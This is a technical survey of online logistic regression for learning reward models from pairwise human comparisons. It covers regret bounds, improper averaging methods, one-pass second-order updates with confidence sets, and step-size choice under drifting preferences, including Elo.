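Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014) showed in *Logistic Regression* that no proper method can replace the exponential constant with one polynomial in the norm bound and still have regret of order log T. A proper method chooses one allowed parameter before seeing the next pair and predicts with it, as gradient descent, the Newton step and refitting all do. Brendan McMahan and Matthew Streeter had asked in 2012 whether any method could achieve such a bound.

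Let the largest possible reward gap be Δ = 2BL. With two or more features, and T below roughly exp(Δ), every proper method has regret of order at least √(ΔT) on some stream. With a single feature, this lower bound becomes Δ^(2/3) T^(1/3), and Hazan and colleagues show that the T^(1/3) rate is tight.

Their construction for two features uses three kinds of comparison. Most comparisons have a very small feature difference and push the second weight up. The rest, at most a fraction 1/Δ, push it down, and their left and right versions push the first weight in opposite directions. The frequent comparisons outweigh the rare ones, so the best second weight is large, and the model assigns high probability to the wrong preference on the rare ones. There the logistic loss is almost a straight line, so its curvature doesn't help locate the best first weight. The sign of that weight depends on whether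 the left or the right version is slightly more common, by a proportion ε.

A parameter with the wrong sign has an expected loss at least ε/20 above the best. Detecting an imbalance of ε takes about 1/ε² rare comparisons, or about Δ/ε² comparisons in total. So after T comparisons a learner can't reliably detect an imbalance of √(Δ/T), and an excess loss of that order in each round adds up to a regret of order √(ΔT).

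Gradient descent's bound is of order Δ√T, and in this regime no proper method can improve on it by more than a factor of about √Δ. The length of the regime depends heavily on the rewards, since exp(Δ) is only 7 at BL = 1 but 22,000 at BL = 5. The theorem gives a rate, but its constants are weak. The factor in front of √(ΔT) is 1/1,300, and the inequalities in the proof can all hold only when Δ is at least about 24. The proof therefore doesn't settle how much regret is unavoidable for a reward model with a largest gap of 10.

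### Averaging predictions over many parameters

Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, avoid the lower bound by keeping a probability distribution over all allowed parameters instead of a single parameter. The distribution starts uniform, and after each answer the method multiplies the density at each θ by the probability that θ assigned to that answer. To predict, it averages σ(z·θ) over the distribution. This is Bayesian updating. It is also the exponentiated gradient update from the previous section, applied to whole parameters instead of scorers. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes such exponential weights as a case of mirror descent.

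In general, no single parameter can reproduce the averaged predictions. Suppose there is one feature, z, and two equally likely parameters, 0 and 4. For z = 1, their predictions are 50% and 98.2%, which average to 74.1%, and a single parameter of 1.05 gives the same prediction. For z = 0.5, however, the average is 69.0%, while the parameter 1.05 gives 62.8%. Methods whose predictions need not match those of any single parameter are called improper.

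To prove the regret bound, suppose first that the distribution covers only N parameters, with equal initial weights. The probability the method assigns to the whole sequence of answers is then the average of the probabilities under the N parameters. This average is at least 1/N times the probability under the best parameter. Total loss is minus the logarithm of the sequence's probability, so the regret is at most log N, whatever T, B and L are.

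For the full set of allowed parameters, consider a copy of the set shrunk by a factor s towards u. It contains a fraction s^d of the volume, and every parameter in it is within 2Bs of u, so its total loss is at most 4BLsT higher. The regret is therefore at most d log(1/s) + 4BLsT. Choosing s = d/(4BLT), when that is below 1, gives

regret ≤ d (1 + log(4BLT/d))

Foster and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, but theirs depends only logarithmically on B, the size of the rewards. They also show that when B is large, even improper methods cannot avoid this logarithmic dependence.

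The difficulty is computing the average, which is an integral over d dimensions with no closed formula. Foster and colleagues approximate it by random sampling in polynomial time but say the algorithm is not practical. Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, put the total computation at order B¹⁸T³⁷ for a fixed number of features. An earlier estimate had T²⁴ instead of T³⁷, which is still impractical. The forecaster with exactly the smallest worst-case regret is no easier to run, because it has to go through all 2^T possible sequences of answers, as *Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors* (2024) points out.

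### Cheaper improper methods

Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi (2020), in *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression*, found a compromise called AIOLI that needs much less computation. It replaces each past loss with a quadratic, as the Newton step in effect does. But where the Newton step uses the worst-case curvature exp(−2BL) for every comparison, AIOLI uses the odds its prediction gave to the observed answer, divided by 1 + 2BL, so it treats a loss as nearly flat only when the prediction was confidently wrong.

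Before each prediction, AIOLI also adds two imaginary comparisons of the incoming pair, one won by each response, and recomputes the parameter. This pulls the predicted gap towards zero, most strongly along directions that past comparisons have hardly measured. Because the parameter depends on the pair, the method is improper. Its regret is at most of order dBL log(BLT). It stores only a d × d matrix and a vector, so it is a one-pass update, and it takes about d² + log T operations per comparison.

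The next table compares the bounds for T = 10,000. Predicting 50% every time guarantees a regret of at most 6,931, so any bound above that is useless.

| Method | BL = 1, d = 10 | BL = 5, d = 10 | BL = 5, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | 600 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Online Newton step | 5,200 | 10 million | 4 billion |
| AIOLI | 155 | 775 | 60,000 |
| Exact averaging | 93 | 109 | 20,000 |

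With ten features, the improper methods have far better guarantees than gradient descent. With 4,096, only gradient descent has a useful guarantee, because its bound doesn't depend on the number of features, d. At BL = 5, the bound for exact averaging takes about 1.9 million comparisons to fall below the bound for gradient descent. Real features may vary mainly along a few directions, which would help the other methods, but these worst-case bounds don't account for that.

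More recently, Di Gennaro and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the averaging itself. They start from a Gaussian distribution instead of a uniform one. The Gaussian has no boundary, which allows faster sampling methods, and each round's sampling starts from the previous round's samples. They keep the regret of order d log(BT) and reduce the total computation to order B³T⁵, again for a fixed number of features. This worst-case figure is still far too large to be practical. At T = 10,000, the settings in their guarantee require more than 10¹⁴ samples per prediction.

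In the experiments, a small constant number of samples was enough. On 2,000 examples from each of three standard classification datasets, averaging and AIOLI performed about equally well, and both had lower loss than gradient descent and the Newton step. None of the datasets contains human preferences. Even with so few samples, the sampler goes back over past data, so the method takes time of order T² and is not a one-pass update.

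For choices among K options, *Mixability made efficient* (Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi, 2021) replaces the awkward distribution with a Gaussian and has a total running time of order T⁴. *Efficient Methods for Online Multiclass Logistic Regression* (Agarwal, Kale and Zimmert, 2021) gives another practical algorithm for that case.

Averaging has another advantage when some parameter ranks every pair in the stream correctly. The best fixed parameter is then as large as B allows, and the gradient descent bound grows with B. Di Gennaro and colleagues show that, once B is large enough, the total loss of averaging no longer depends on it. The loss is at most (d − 1) log(4L/m) plus a constant times log d, where m is the smallest gap by which a correct parameter of length 1 separates a winner from a loser. With ten features and m equal to 1% of its largest possible value, the first term is 48 for a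 stream of any length. Without such a gap, the norm bound is harder to remove. According to *Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features* (2026), it is still unknown whether random features from an unknown distribution allow a logarithmic bound that depends only on d and T.

### What low prediction regret does not guarantee

Regret measures loss relative to the best fixed parameter. If the features leave out what people care about, that parameter may predict barely better than a coin flip, and an algorithm with zero regret will do no better.

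If the Bradley-Terry model is right, low regret limits the error in the predicted win rates. The expected extra loss from predicting p when the true win rate is q is at least 2(p − q)². An average regret of 0.06 therefore limits the mean squared error to 0.03, which is a root-mean-square error of at most about 17 percentage points. This is an average over the pairs in the stream, so rare kinds of pairs can have much larger errors.

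Accurate win rates don't determine the rewards. Predicting a reward gap of 12 when the true gap is 10 adds about 0.00005 to the expected loss per comparison, or half a unit over 10,000 comparisons. And in directions that the stream barely covers, the parameter can be almost anything, as in the earlier example where a model with tiny regret ranked one of the worst responses first. Tang and colleagues give a similar warning about Elo, which can fail to produce a consistent ranking when opponents are chosen arbitrarily, even if the players have a true order. Training a language model to maximise the reward makes this worse, because the training favours responses with unusually high scores, which may be unlike any that people have compared. Decision regret, covered later, directly measures the loss from choosing responses by their learned rewards.

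Regret also measures the whole sequence of parameters, but a developer usually wants to deploy only one. If the comparisons are independent draws from one distribution, the average of θ_1 to θ_T is a safe choice because its expected loss exceeds the best achievable by at most the average regret. If the distribution changes, for example from casual questions to programming, neither the average nor the last parameter has that guarantee.

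A guarantee for θ itself needs stronger assumptions. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves one for a one-pass update, but it assumes that a true parameter generates the answers. The distance to that parameter is measured in a local norm, which gives little weight to directions the data have not covered.

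## Can an update that sees each comparison once match refitting on all of them?

One-pass updates can largely match refitting. The error of the best ones depends on the number of comparisons, the number of features and κ in the same way as the error of refitting. But refitting is still better when rewards are large, and the constants in the one-pass proofs are so big that the guarantees are vacuous for a reward model with thousands of features and tens of thousands of comparisons.

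To come this close, the update has to keep both the current parameter and a matrix that records how well past comparisons determine the parameter in each direction.

### Why a single step size wastes information

Suppose 990 of the first 1,000 pairs differ only in feature one and the other 10 differ only in feature two. Let every feature difference have length 1 and let the responses be evenly matched, so each comparison has a curvature of ¼ along its own direction. The total curvature is 247.5 for the first weight and 2.5 for the second. The standard error of a refitted weight is about one over the square root of its total curvature, or 0.064 for the first weight and 0.63 for the second.

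Now another comparison arrives, with a surprise of 0.5. Refitting moves the relevant weight by roughly the surprise divided by the total curvature, including the new comparison's, which is 0.002 if the pair differs in feature one and 0.18 if it differs in feature two. A gradient step with η = 0.5 moves the weight by 0.25 either way. For the first weight that is about four standard errors, so one noisy answer spoils an estimate based on 990 comparisons.

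To match refitting, η would have to be 0.004 for the first weight and 0.36 for the second. Shrinking η over time doesn't help, because once it is small enough for the first weight, the second hardly moves.

### Replacing the history with a matrix

Refitting minimises the newest loss plus the total loss on all earlier comparisons. Near its minimum, that earlier total is shaped like a bowl, and a quadratic function approximates it well. Faury and colleagues used this in 2022 to avoid storing the comparisons. Their update is

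θ_{t+1} = the allowed θ that minimises ℓ_t(θ) + (1/2η) (θ − θ_t)ᵀ C_t (θ − θ_t)

where C_t is the accumulated curvature,

C_t = λI + Σ_{i<t} σ′(z_i·θ_{i+1}) z_i z_iᵀ

The positive number λ makes C_t invertible even before the comparisons have covered every direction. The update is the earlier implicit update with ordinary distance replaced by the local norm, which is √(vᵀC_t v) for a vector v. C_t weights each comparison by the slope of the logistic curve, computed just after the update on that comparison. Refitting would recompute all those slopes whenever θ changed.

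At η = 1, the quadratic gives past losses their full weight, and a larger η gives them less. The proofs require η to grow with BL, because the slope of the logistic curve can change a lot between the current parameter and the true one.

The method's update has no closed formula, so each round needs about log t iterations, and its guarantee needs a warm-up phase to narrow the set of allowed parameters. Yu-Jie Zhang and Masashi Sugiyama removed both drawbacks in 2023. They replaced the newest loss with its second-order approximation at θ_t, which keeps the curvature as well as the slope and makes the whole objective quadratic. The saving in computation is limited because, as long as the bound B plays no part, the iterations it avoids solve for a single number, the pair's new reward gap, as in the earlier implicit update.

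Both methods were for single actions rather than comparisons. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the one-pass paper, applies the second-order update to reward models by replacing the action's features with the feature difference z.

### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm starts with θ_1 = 0 and C_1 = λI. After each answer it does the following.

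1. Add the newest curvature: W_t = C_t + η p_t(1 − p_t) z_t z_tᵀ
2. Take the preconditioned step: θ′ = θ_t + η (y_t − p_t) W_t⁻¹ z_t
3. Project: θ_{t+1} = the allowed θ closest to θ′ in the local norm of W_t
4. Store the curvature at the new point: C_{t+1} = C_t + σ′(z_t·θ_{t+1}) z_t z_tᵀ

It then discards z_t and y_t. The temporary matrix W_t comes from the curvature term in the approximation of the newest loss and shortens the step along z_t. "Preconditioned" means that the inverse matrix rescales the gradient, so the parameter moves less in directions with a lot of accumulated curvature. The projection in the local norm uses the same weighting, so it mainly changes the poorly measured weights. Multiplying θ′ by B/‖θ′‖, as gradient descent does, would shrink all weights in the same proportion.

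This update looks much like the online Newton step, but its multiplier is far smaller. At BL = 5, the Newton step multiplies its preconditioned gradient by about 44,000, because its guarantee has to cover arbitrary answers. The multiplier here is η = ½ log 2 + BL + 1, or about 6.3. Li and colleagues can use the smaller multiplier because they assume that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with some true parameter θ*.

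This example step uses two features, θ_t = (0, 0) and η = 2. Past comparisons have measured the first weight well and the second badly, so C_t has 8 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A pair with z = (1, 1) arrives and the first response wins. The predicted chance of that was 50%, so the surprise is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25.

Inverting W_t from scratch would take about d³ operations. But W_t differs from C_t only by a multiple of zzᵀ, and for such a change the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

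(C + c zzᵀ)⁻¹ = C⁻¹ − c (C⁻¹z)(C⁻¹z)ᵀ / (1 + c zᵀC⁻¹z)

The program therefore stores C⁻¹ instead of C. Here C⁻¹z = (0.125, 1), zᵀC⁻¹z = 1.125 and c = ηp(1 − p) = 0.5. Multiplying the formula by z gives

W⁻¹z = C⁻¹z / (1 + c zᵀC⁻¹z) = (0.125, 1)/1.5625 = (0.08, 0.64)

We multiply this by η and the surprise, which leaves it unchanged because 2 × 0.5 = 1, so θ moves to (0.08, 0.64). A gradient step that changed the pair's gap by the same amount would have moved each weight by 0.36. With B = 1, the new θ is inside the allowed set and needs no projection.

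The new gap is 0.72, which corresponds to a win rate of 67.3% and a slope of 0.220. The last line adds 0.220 zzᵀ to C, and the same formula with c = 0.220 gives the new inverse:

| C⁻¹ | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.122 | −0.022 |
| Weight 2 | −0.022 | 0.824 |

The uncertainty about the second weight has dropped from 1 to 0.824, while the uncertainty about the first has dropped only from 0.125 to 0.122. The negative entries mean that errors in the two weights now tend to have opposite signs, because the comparison measured only their sum.

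The exact implicit update would have moved the gap to 0.73, almost the same as the second-order update, while a linear approximation would have moved it to 1.125. The second-order approximation is less reliable after a confident mistake. If the model predicts a gap of 7 and the first response loses, the curvature at the old parameter is close to zero, so the approximation is nearly linear. With η zᵀC⁻¹z = 20, the second-order update would take the gap to −12.6 before projection, while the implicit update would stop at −0.5. A large λ prevents this by keeping zᵀC⁻¹z small.

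### What an update costs

Li and colleagues describe the updates as constant-time. The time per update doesn't grow with t, but each update takes about d² operations, as the Newton step does. Li and colleagues derive the d² figure without the projection, although their guarantee includes it. Zhang and colleagues report that the constrained step takes about d³ operations, which is 69 billion for d = 4,096. Checking whether the step has left the allowed set takes only d operations, so a program could project only when it has to.

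Updating the matrix takes more computation than the gradient descent updates counted earlier, which needed 30,000 gradient evaluations against 300,000 for one final refit. One gradient takes about d operations and one matrix update about d². With d = 4,096 and T = 30,000, the matrix updates together take roughly 400 times as many operations as a single refit at the end, but about 36 times fewer than refitting after every comparison. The matrix takes less storage than the feature differences once t exceeds d. After 30,000 comparisons, the feature differences take up 123 million numbers and the matrix 16.8 million.

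A d × d matrix still takes a lot of memory for large models, so in their language-model experiments Li and colleagues approximate its effect without storing it, as a later section describes.

### How close the parameter is to the truth

With suitable η and λ, Li and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round at once,

√( (θ* − θ_t)ᵀ C_t (θ* − θ_t) ) ≤ β_t

where β_t is of order √d (log(t/δ))². The allowed parameters that satisfy this inequality form the confidence set, an ellipsoid around θ_t that is narrow in well-measured directions. For any vector v, the error in v·θ_t is then at most β_t √(vᵀC_t⁻¹v). After the worked step, this is 0.35β_t for the first weight and 0.91β_t for the second.

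These widths provide the warning missing from the earlier example with four responses, where 999 of 1,000 comparisons were between a1 and a2. The model gave a1 a reward of 1.1 and a4, the response that is actually best, a reward of 0.1. With λ = 1 and, for illustration, β = 2, the allowance for a1 is 1.83, because its reward depends on the first weight, which only one comparison had measured. The allowance for a4 is 0.13. Subtracting the allowances leaves a1 at −0.73, a2 at −0.83, a3 at 0 and a4 at −0.03. A developer who picks the highest gets a3, which is 0.1 worse than a4, instead of a1, which is 1.0 worse. This is the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues, using an allowance that a one-pass update can compute.

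### Where the factor √κ comes from

Li and colleagues compare their result with earlier analyses of refitting, including that of Zhu and colleagues. Those analyses use the norm based on V_t = λI + Σ z_i z_iᵀ, which ignores the slopes, and give an error bound of order κ√d. Every slope is at least 1/κ, so the local norm is at least 1/√κ times the V_t norm. In the V_t norm, the one-pass bound is therefore of order √(κd), which is smaller than the earlier bound by a factor of √κ.

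A case with one feature shows why the older bounds were too large. Suppose people compare the same pair n times, with z = 1. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), which equals σ′, the slope at the true gap, so the observed win rate has a standard deviation of √(σ′/n). Dividing by the slope converts this error in the win rate into an error in the gap of 1/√(nσ′). Multiplying by √n to match the norm based on V_t gives 1/√σ′, which is at most √κ. The older argument divides by the smallest slope and uses a noise bound that ignores how predictable the answers are, which gives κ. It combines the flattest part of the curve with the noisiest answers, which can't occur together because answers are noisiest where the curve is steepest.

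This calculation uses the refitted estimate, so the factor √κ comes from a better analysis and gives no reason to prefer the one-pass update to refitting. Newer analyses of refitting confirm this. According to Zhang and colleagues, three papers from 2024 show that the error of the refitted parameter does not depend on κ when the error is measured in a norm that takes the slopes into account. One of them, by Junghyun Lee and colleagues, also removes the dependence on the norm of θ* from the leading term of the resulting regret bound.

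The one-pass bound of Zhang and colleagues still grows roughly as the square of that norm, which they attribute to using each comparison only once. At BL = 5 and T = 30,000, ignoring constant factors, this dependence makes their bound about 33 times larger than the one for refitting. They suggest that a warm-up phase might reduce the dependence, as it does in a related problem with more than two outcomes.

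In their simulations, the one-pass update had somewhat higher regret than refitting but took a small fraction of the computation. They first tested seven algorithms on choosing actions with success-or-failure feedback, averaging over 10 runs, with true parameters of length 3, 5 and 7, for which κ was 21, 137 and 963 respectively. Lee and colleagues' algorithm, which refits, had the lowest regret and the longest running time. The one-pass update did about as well as Faury and colleagues' method or slightly better, and ran faster. An older one-pass method, with a guarantee proportional to κ, was the fastest but had relatively large regret, which suggests that the slopes matter in practice as well as in the proofs. In a second set of simulations, where the feedback was a count, the one-pass update took about a thousandth of the computation of refitting, again with a modest increase in regret.

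### Bounding the error with an imaginary average

The proof by Zhang and colleagues starts, like the one for gradient descent, by tracking the distance to a fixed parameter, here θ*. Summing over the rounds gives

‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ_1 − θ*‖² + 2η Σ_s [ℓ_s(θ*) − ℓ_s(θ_{s+1})] − ⅔ Σ_s ‖θ_{s+1} − θ_s‖²

with each distance in the local norm of its round. The sum in the middle compares the true parameter with the updated ones, each scored on the comparison it has just learned from. The updated parameters have seen the answer, so they usually fit it better than θ* does. The proof has to show that this advantage grows slowly.

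The difficulty is that θ_{s+1} depends on the answer y_s, which rules out the standard results on sums of random errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare both sides with a quantity that is fixed before the answer arrives, apart from the answer itself. Let P_s be a Gaussian distribution centred on θ_s with covariance (3/2)η C_s⁻¹. The mix loss is

m_s = −log( average over θ from P_s of exp(−ℓ_s(θ)) )

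For comparisons, this is the loss of a forecaster that averages its predictions over many parameters, as the improper method of Foster and colleagues does. The average appears only in the proof, so nobody has to compute it.

A betting argument shows that θ* can't do much worse than the average. Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of money, and each round multiplies it by the averaged probability of the observed answer divided by its true probability. If the first response truly wins with probability q and the averaged probability is a, the expected multiplier is q(a/q) + (1 − q)(1 − a)/(1 − q) = 1. The game is fair, so the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. The logarithm of the gambler's money is Σℓ_s(θ*) − Σm_s, so with probability at least 99% this difference stays below log 100, or 4.6, however long the stream runs. The corresponding bound in Zhang and Sugiyama's 2023 proof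 grows like (log t)³.

We still have to show that the average does not do much worse than the updated parameters. The mix loss is the minimum, over all distributions Q, of the average loss under Q plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to P_s, so any Q gives an upper bound. We choose Q to be P_s shifted so that its centre is θ_{s+1}. The divergence is then ‖θ_{s+1} − θ_s‖²/(3η). The main inequality multiplies this by 2η, which gives ⅔‖θ_{s+1} − θ_s‖², and its last term cancels that exactly. The remainder comes from the spread of Q around its centre. It shrinks as curvature accumulates and adds up to order ηd log t, much as the 1/t terms did for the Newton step.

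The resulting β_t grows only as √(d log t), whereas Li and colleagues' bound contains (log t)². For t = 30,000, √(log t) is 3.2 and (log t)² is 106. Joongkyu Lee and Min-hwan Oh reported a similar improvement in 2025 for choices among several options, but Zhang and colleagues argue that Lee and Oh's proof relies on a condition that is unlikely to hold in general.

### What the constants amount to

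Li and colleagues posted the second version of their paper in June 2025 and a third in October. The second version sets

η = ½ log 2 + BL + 1 and λ = 84√2 η(dL² + BL³)

The following calculation is not from the paper. For B = L = 1 and d = 4,096, η is 2.35 and λ is about 1.14 million. Each comparison adds σ′zzᵀ to the curvature. Since σ′ is at most ¼ and the squared length of z is at most 4, this adds at most 1 in any direction. If z pointed in the same direction for all 30,000 comparisons in one of the paper's experiments, the data would add at most 2.6% of λ to the curvature in that direction. If the comparisons were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, they would add at most about 7 in each.

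The next table gives the smallest number of comparisons whose curvature could equal λ in every direction, with B = L = 1. The last column uses the constants of Zhang and colleagues, with z rescaled because they assume its length is at most 1.

| Features d | λ, Li and colleagues | Comparisons needed | Comparisons needed, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 840 | 1,700 | 670 |
| 10 | 3,100 | 31,000 | 17,000 |
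| 100 | 28,000 | 2.8 million | 1.7 million |
| 4,096 | 1.14 million | 4.7 billion | 2.8 billion |

The theory's algorithm could plausibly be used with ten features, but it learns very slowly with 4,096 features and 30,000 comparisons. In the second case, the local norm is almost the same as ordinary distance, and the algorithm is almost gradient descent with a constant step size of η/λ, about two millionths. If people compared the same pair 30,000 times, its feature difference had the maximum length of 2, and the first response always won, the predicted win rate would rise from 50% to only 53%. Refitting would raise it to 88%, the highest value that B = 1 allows.

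The confidence set is no more informative, because it contains every allowed parameter. Its radius β_t, calculated from the terms in Li and colleagues' proof, is above 14,000 after 30,000 comparisons, while no two allowed parameters are more than about 2,170 apart in the local norm. With Zhang and colleagues' constants, the radius is 1,707, only slightly more than the largest possible distance of 1,695, but the set still excludes no allowed parameter.

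Most of this is probably an artifact of the proof. Controlling the error of the second-order approximation requires a λ of only about 279 at B = L = 1, regardless of the number of features. Nearly all of the 1.14 million is a term proportional to d, which comes from the step that bounds the loss of the imaginary Gaussian average. The algorithm never uses that Gaussian. A developer would sensibly choose a far smaller λ, but these theorems would not cover the result.

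## How does the step size trade stability against adaptation?

With a large step size, the estimated reward parameter follows changes in people's preferences quickly but also fluctuates in response to individual answers. A small step size averages over more answers, so the estimate changes more slowly when preferences do. Both effects are easy to calculate for a constant step size. The best compromise depends on how fast the true parameter moves and whether it keeps moving in the same direction.

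### Noise and memory

Take a single feature, with z = 1 in every comparison and a true parameter θ* = 1, so the first response wins 73% of the time. Let u be the error θ − θ*. Close to the truth, the predicted win rate is off by about hu, where h = σ′(1) = 0.197 is the curvature of the expected loss. Online gradient descent then gives

u_{t+1} ≈ (1 − ηh) u_t + η × noise

where the noise is the answer minus its true average of 0.731. Each comparison removes a fraction ηh of the old error, so the influence of an answer falls by a factor of 2.7 every 1/(ηh) ≈ 5.1/η comparisons. This number is the memory of the update.

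The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), which is again h. In the long run, the variance V of the error has to stay the same from one comparison to the next:

V = (1 − ηh)² V + η² h

The solution, V = η/(2 − ηh), is about η/2 and barely depends on the curvature h. Where the logistic curve is flat, the update corrects errors slowly, but the answers are also more predictable, so the long-run noise is about the same for evenly matched and lopsided pairs. The memory does vary with the true gap, and is 22/η at a gap of 3.

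The same cancellation happens with many features if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Every direction that the comparisons cover has a long-run variance of about η/2, so the predicted gap of a pair has a variance of about η‖z‖²/2, regardless of d. But the memory grows with d. If feature differences of length 2 are spread evenly over 4,096 directions and the responses are evenly matched, the average curvature in each direction is 1/4,096. At η = 0.1, the memory is then about 41,000 comparisons. A stream of 30,000, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, would be too short for the parameters to reach their long-run behaviour.

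### When the truth moves

Now let θ* rise by δ = 0.001 per comparison. After 100 comparisons, the true win rate has gone from 73.1% to 75.0%. The parameter follows at a distance, the lag, at which each correction just makes up for the latest movement. This requires ηh × lag = δ, so the lag is δ/(ηh), and

mean squared error ≈ η/2 + (δ/(ηh))²

| η | Memory | Standard deviation | Lag | Mean squared error |
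|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 509 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 0.047 | 108 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.053 |

With a fixed truth, η = 0.01 would be the best of the three. Here it is the worst by far. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the best step size:

η³ = 4(δ/h)²

which is 0.047 in this example. A drift eight times as fast needs a step size only four times as large, and the smallest achievable error is also four times as large.

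A step size that is too small adds more error than one that is too large by the same factor, because the squared lag grows with 1/η² while the noise grows only with η. A quarter of the best step size gives an error of 0.19, and four times the best gives 0.095. A developer who is unsure of the drift is therefore safer choosing a larger one. The calculation treats h as constant, so it applies only while the true gap stays near 1. At a gap of 3, the best step size for the same drift is η = 0.125.

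A general theorem by Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, has the same structure. Let μ be the smallest curvature of the expected loss in any direction, s² a bound on the variance of the gradient noise, and Δ a bound on the root-mean-square movement of the truth per round. Up to a constant factor, the expected squared error after t rounds is at most

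(1 − μη)^t × initial squared error + ηs²/μ + (Δ/(μη))²

The three terms are the remaining starting error, the noise and the lag. Minimising the sum of the last two gives η = (2Δ²/(μs²))^(1/3), which is 0.037 for μ = s² = 0.197 and Δ = 0.001. This is smaller than the 0.047 from the direct calculation because the noise term in the bound is twice as large. The cube-root rule applies when the drift is small relative to the noise. In the example, it would stop applying only if the truth moved by roughly half a unit with every comparison. The best step would then be as large as the curvature allows.

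The bound can be weak for reward models because μ can be small. The curvature can be as low as 1/κ on the flat parts of the logistic curve, and the lag term contains 1/μ². At BL = 5, this alone could multiply the bound by almost 500 million in the worst case over all allowed parameters.

The cube-root rule is also based on the worst case, in which the drift is always in the same direction. Suppose the truth still moves by 0.001 per comparison, but up or down at random. The movements partly cancel, and the mean squared error becomes η/2 + δ²/(2ηh). The best step size is now δ/√h, or 0.0023, about 21 times smaller than for steady drift, and the error is 16 times smaller. Cutler and colleagues assume only a limit on the size of each movement, so their bound has to cover steady drift as well. Using the step size for random drift when the drift is steady is the worse mistake, because a step size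 of 0.0023 then produces a lag of more than 2, which makes the model badly wrong, whereas using 0.047 on random drift gives an error of about 0.024.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds with the given features, θ* moves only when people's preferences change, not when new kinds of prompts and responses arrive. But if the features leave out something people care about, the best parameter depends on the mix of pairs, so a new language model that writes different responses shifts it. Those responses may also depend on the reward model used to train the language model. Cutler and colleagues extend their theorem to data that change with the current parameter. The target is then an equilibrium, a parameter that best fits the data that result from using it.

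### What constant-step Elo converges to

Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove results about Elo, which uses a constant step, without the linear approximation used above. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that skills are fixed and that a fixed distribution determines who plays whom. The next ratings then depend only on the current ones and the next game, so the ratings form a Markov chain. If no group of players is cut off from the rest, the distribution of the ratings converges, although the ratings themselves keep changing.

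For n players with true ratings between −M and M (in units of θ, not chess points), the average variance of a rating in the long run is at most

3 exp(2M) η/(nλ)

Here λ measures how well the pairings connect the players. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix built from the pairing probabilities. If all pairings are equally likely, nλ is about 2, and for M = 1 the bound is 11η, while the calculation above suggests η/2. So the proof confirms that the variance is at most proportional to the step size, but its constant is probably over 20 times too large.

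Constant-step Elo also slightly exaggerates rating differences on average, even though its average predicted win rate is exactly right when nothing caps the ratings. In the one-feature example, the average movement of θ is zero in the long run, so the average of σ(θ) must equal σ(1). The logistic curve bends downwards for positive gaps, so a fluctuating θ can have the right average win rate only if its own average is slightly above the true value of 1. The excess is about 0.12η, or 0.012 at η = 0.1, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.22.

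Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti measure how fast Elo converges by running two copies on the same games from different starting ratings. Each game multiplies the expected squared distance between the copies by at most 1 − exp(−2M)ηλ/8. For 100 players, M = 1 and η = 0.1, this distance falls by a factor of 2.7 within at most about 590 games per player. The linear approximation gives about 25, so this bound is also loose.

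Both numbers depend on λ, which can be very small. In one of their experiments, 40 players form two groups of 20, and only one permitted pairing links the groups. If all permitted pairings are equally likely, λ is about 200 times smaller than if everyone could play everyone. Ratings within each group soon become accurate, but the difference between the groups takes far longer to learn. A reward model has the same problem if, for example, people almost never compare long responses with short ones.

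These theorems assume fixed skills. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti leave open whether one can prove that Elo tracks changing skills, although tracking them is a common reason for using it.

### Correct averages without a true parameter

Angelopoulos and colleagues drop the assumption that a true parameter exists. Their condition, gradient equilibrium, requires the average gradient over the stream to approach zero. For a reward model, this means

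(1/T) Σ_t (y_t − p_t) z_t → 0

For Elo, the condition means that average predicted and actual win rates match, as described earlier, for every player who keeps appearing in a fixed share of the games. With a constant step size and no projection, the left-hand side of the condition equals (θ_{T+1} − θ_1)/(ηT), so the condition holds exactly when θ grows more slowly than T.

Larger steps bring the average prediction error close to zero sooner. If θ in the one-feature example has moved by 1 after 10,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted win rate is 0.001 at η = 0.1 and 0.01 at η = 0.01. Individual predictions are noisier with the larger step, but errors in opposite directions cancel in the average.

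Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that θ grows slowly enough if the loss includes a lasso penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. They leave open whether the plain Elo update also guarantees this. One of their lemmas is in fact enough to show it. By the lemma, the surprise y − p times the predicted gap z·θ never exceeds 0.279. Expanding the square, as in the regret proof, gives

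‖θ_{t+1}‖² ≤ ‖θ_t‖² + 0.558η + η²‖z_t‖²

so with bounded features the norm of θ grows at most like √T. The average gradient therefore vanishes at least as fast as 1/√T, without a penalty or a cap and for any sequence of answers.

With a constant step size, regret can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, T. In the one-feature example, long-run noise raises the expected loss by about hV/2, or 0.049η per comparison, so at η = 0.1 the regret is about 49 after 10,000 comparisons. Shrinking the step size like 1/√t guarantees both low regret and a vanishing average gradient when the parameters are bounded, but that average may vanish more slowly than with a constant step.

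The experiment on Chatbot Arena data shows the same trade-off. Among the constant step sizes tried, the largest removed the average bias fastest but had the highest prediction loss. The second largest gave a much better compromise. A lasso penalty smoothed the predictions slightly but left a small permanent bias. Shrinking the step size over time made the ratings much smoother, though the bias went to zero more slowly.

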